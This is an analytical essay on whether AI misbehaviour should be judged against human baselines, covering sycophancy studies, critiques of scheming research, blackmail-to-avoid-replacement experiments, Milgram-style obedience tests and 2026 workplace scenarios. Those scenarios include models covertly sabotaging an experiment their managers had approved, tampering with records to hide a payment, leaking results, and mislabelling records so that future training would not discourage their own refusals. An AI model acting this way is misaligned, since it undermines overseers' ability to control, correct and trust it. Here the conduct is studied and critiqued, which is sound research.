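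The human advice wasn't typical either. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint of the same study that it came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists. Friends talking face to face might be gentler. The preprint's stated aim was to describe how common endorsement is, "not to define ideal model behavior".

ELEPHANT, a related set of measures, covers other ways of protecting a user's self-image. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with people who had answered the same requests for advice.

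| Behaviour | Models (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76 | 22 |
| Uses indirect language | 87 | 20 |
| Suggests only ways of coping | 53 | 17 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 90 | 60 |

Some of these differences matter more than others. Someone who asks how to stop worrying about unanswered texts may benefit from reassurance, and 22% could be too little. Accepting a user's assumptions is more worrying when the user was nearly hit by a car while longboarding and wants to become "more fearless". The researchers don't treat the human answers as correct, so someone still has to decide which differences are faults.

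Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. Models and people often disagree about moral questions, so a model that sides with a poster may sincerely hold a different view, meaning it would give anyone the same verdict. To separate disagreement from flattery, the researchers first asked seven models to evaluate the narrator of a Reddit post, then presented the same post as the user's own message.

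When a model had criticised the narrator, it often withheld the criticism from the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 46.3%. The opposite shift was much rarer. Moral disagreement can't explain this, because the researchers compared each model with itself. But the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second didn't, so some models may have held back because nobody had asked for their judgement.

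*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses another test that doesn't need human answers. It gives a model each side's account of the same conflict. If the model tells both parties that they did nothing wrong and the other is to blame, at least one of them has received bad advice.

These tests can show that a model flatters users, but not whether it does so more than people would. Many people criticise a stranger's behaviour more freely than a friend's. To find out whether models differ from people, researchers would have to give people both versions of the same posts.

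Some evidence of harm also doesn't depend on how people usually give advice. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more in the right than those who talked to a critical version, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's replies more highly. In another experiment, sycophantic replies had much the same effect on people's judgement whether they believed the writer was a person or an AI. Flattery from people can evidently do this kind of damage too, so a model that flatters no more than people do can still cause harm.

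### What would show that a model is scheming?

Some safety researchers report that models are already scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) think the evidence is too weak to support strong claims either way. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and say they want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

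They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But when he studied recordings of every session, he found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim's signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs long and repeatedly demanded an orange.

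Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in research on scheming.

- Anecdotes. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him about being blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.
- Missing control conditions. Many studies show only that models sometimes misbehave. But "perfect behaviour is not an adequate null hypothesis", because any system that varies will sometimes do the wrong thing by accident.
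- Unclear theory. A model that receives two conflicting goals may waver between them. If the goals are to finish some maths problems and to shut down, this looks like resistance to human control. If they are to recommend one dessert and to recommend a better one, nobody worries.
- Mental language. Researchers write that models "pretend" or are "willing" to cause harm. The critics compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

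Human results would help most with the second criticism. If people given the same conflicting instructions also wavered, wavering alone would be poor evidence of a hidden goal. The actor comparison is less convincing when a model can take real actions, because an agent with access to a company's email can send a real threat, whatever role it is playing.

The critics also discuss the reply that researchers should accept weaker evidence for scheming because it could be catastrophic. They answer that the importance of a claim shouldn't change how we judge whether it is true. That is right, but it leaves open how much evidence we need before taking precautions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if a model is scheming. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of scheming is above 1%. A company could reasonably adopt it at 5% while agreeing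 that nobody has shown the model schemes.

### Blackmail and the missing human group

In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers gave a model a role at a fictional company and information showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

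No published study appears to have tested people in the same scenario, so we don't know how much of the behaviour is specific to models and how much comes from a story that leads towards blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues note that the experiment's designers closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal.

Researchers could compare models with people in two ways. They could ask people to continue the story as the AI, which would be easy to run and would show how strongly the plot suggests blackmail. But a person who writes a blackmail email for a character hasn't shown any willingness to blackmail. Researchers could instead give people a realistic job with something to lose and see what they do. That would address the question more directly, but no ethics committee would let researchers make the threat of dismissal and the affair seem real.

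There is some evidence that the models weren't just playing along with a story. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the original report, says Claude misbehaved less when it stated it was in a test and more when it stated the situation was real. It also says Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

Obedience to authority offers a closer human comparison. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment* (Pihlakas and Dagohoy, 2026) reports a version with 11 models. Most reached or came close to the maximum shock before refusing.

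In Milgram's baseline condition, 65% of participants went on to the maximum shock. But Robbins questions whether that figure measures obedience in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, citing a new analysis of the recordings, which found that people who kept giving shocks had stopped following other parts of the procedure. The models may also have read about Milgram in training, which his participants could not have done. Whatever the best comparison is, few people would want an AI system to be as obedient as Milgram's participants, since the experiments became famous because the typical behaviour was so disturbing.

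### How models behaved in 2026

Several newer models no longer attempt blackmail in this kind of test. *From 8B to frontier*, a study from May 2026, tested 22 models on scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of Claude Opus misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs, even when told that nobody would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 100% of runs of the murder scenario.

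A model can have a low rate of misbehavior in a test partly because it recognizes that it is being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

Lynch and colleagues then looked for new failures in simulated workplaces, running each scenario 20 times per model. They published the results on Anthropic's research blog.

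In one scenario, a model helping with AI research objected to an experiment on ethical grounds, but its managers told it to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did. Open interference was more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 runs but told the team each time.

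In another, the founder of a failing company wanted help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Some runs went wrong in the opposite way, with GPT-5.5 warning investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

A third scenario tested whether models leaked confidential safety results after their managers had dismissed their concerns. Direct leaks were rare. Claude Opus 4.7 had the most, with three in 20 runs. But in one published case, Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't contact outsiders itself and instead helped a hesitant employee do so.

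Twenty runs are too few to measure a rate precisely. If a model acts covertly in 11 of 20 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and if it does so in none, the rate could still be as high as 16%. The researchers also adjusted their scenarios while testing particular models, so another model's low rate may only mean that they didn't find the situation in which it fails.

Their fourth study had a much better control condition. Models read 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, and had to label each record "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant". In one version, the prompt said that developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to discourage such behaviour in future models. In the other, it said they would use records labelled "compliant" for this purpose.

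Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time in the first version and 3.3% in the second. The records were identical, so the stated consequence must have influenced the labels. This answers part of the criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp*, because random error would not favour whichever label protects the refusals. Most models from other companies were much less affected, but the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to approve of.

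When the researchers added an option to decline, Claude models usually took it. Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time in the first version.

Lynch and colleagues report no human comparison group for any of these scenarios. People might well do something similar in the labelling task. Jurors sometimes acquit a defendant they believe is guilty because they object to the punishment. If people did behave the same way, the behaviour wouldn't be peculiar to AI, but a company that relies on the labels would still have wrong ones.

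### Is matching people good enough?

A human baseline is useful even when it doesn't set the standard. If people and models fail equally often, the instructions or the situation may be at fault, and changing them could help both. If only models fail, their training is a more likely cause. A manager choosing between a person and a model also needs to know how both behave. All else being equal, it would be a mistake to reject a model that falsified 1% of records if the only alternative was a person who falsified 5%.

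Köbis and colleagues point out that even if machines were no more willing to cheat than people, easier delegation could increase the total amount of cheating. Suppose people make 100 dishonest requests a year to human agents, who carry out 42 of them. If AI agents make delegating so easy that people make 1,000 requests, and the agents also carry out 42%, there will be 420 dishonest acts.

Copies of a model can also share a weakness. Suppose two bookkeepers each miss a certain kind of fraud 5% of the time, and one checks the other's work. If their errors are independent, they will both miss the fraud in 0.25% of cases (0.05 × 0.05). If two copies of a model do this work instead, and each also misses 5% of cases but always the same ones, they will both miss the fraud in 5% of cases. The pair of copies then fails 20 times as often as the pair of people, even though each copy is as reliable as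 each person.

Real errors usually fall between these extremes, since people with the same training share blind spots and copies of a model can give different answers. The labelling study shows why the problem matters for AI oversight. A model that monitors another may share the objection that led the other to misbehave, and so may fail to report the misbehaviour.

*Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difference in flattery. A human flatterer usually wants something from a particular person, and colleagues may notice and mock it. A model's flattery comes from tendencies that apply to all its users, usually in private conversations. Even if a model flattered each user no more than an ordinary person would, it could still mislead far more people than any individual could.

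Having many copies has advantages too. Developers can test a model thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and fixing one fault can improve every copy. This is partly why it is reasonable to ask more of a widely used model than of one employee. How much more depends on the job. An error rate that is tolerable in a chatbot that suggests recipes may be unacceptable in an agent that can move money.

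### The same evidence for reasoning and scheming

A critic who says a model's good arguments are only patterns from its training text should accept that its threats may be too, and shouldn't settle for weak evidence when the behaviour is sinister. Likewise, a safety researcher who treats a model's written plan as conclusive evidence that it schemes should accept a written proof as evidence that it reasons, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

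The blackmail experiment shows how tempting it is to judge models by a different standard from people. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a run in which GPT-4.5 wrote that it should exploit the executive's "sensitive personal situation", then drafted the threat. According to the article, any court would call it intent if a human extortionist had written the same thing. The article claims only that the model's behaviour makes most sense as a response to the threat of replacement, not that the model has "true" intentions.

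Before reading the note, a court would also assume that the human extortionist had beliefs and desires. We can't assume that about a model, and its written reasoning may not show what produced its action. That reasoning is still evidence, and it becomes stronger if the model's behaviour changes as its stated reason would lead us to expect, for example if it makes fewer threats when it no longer faces replacement. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* warns against relying on a single rate of misbehaviour without having a person read what the model did in each run.

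An action's harm doesn't depend on whether the agent reasoned about it. If an agent deletes the record of a secret payment, investors lose information they needed, even if the agent didn't understand the fraud and only continued a familiar kind of text. Either way, the operator has good reason to restrict the agent's access. People who think models never really reason should be as concerned about the deleted record as people who think they do.

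The process still matters when deciding how to prevent similar cases. In some runs, GPT-5.5 helped the founder and showed no sign of having noticed the fraud. A clearer warning about suspicious payments might prevent that. The warning would do little to stop Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had read its managers' decision and secretly worked against it.
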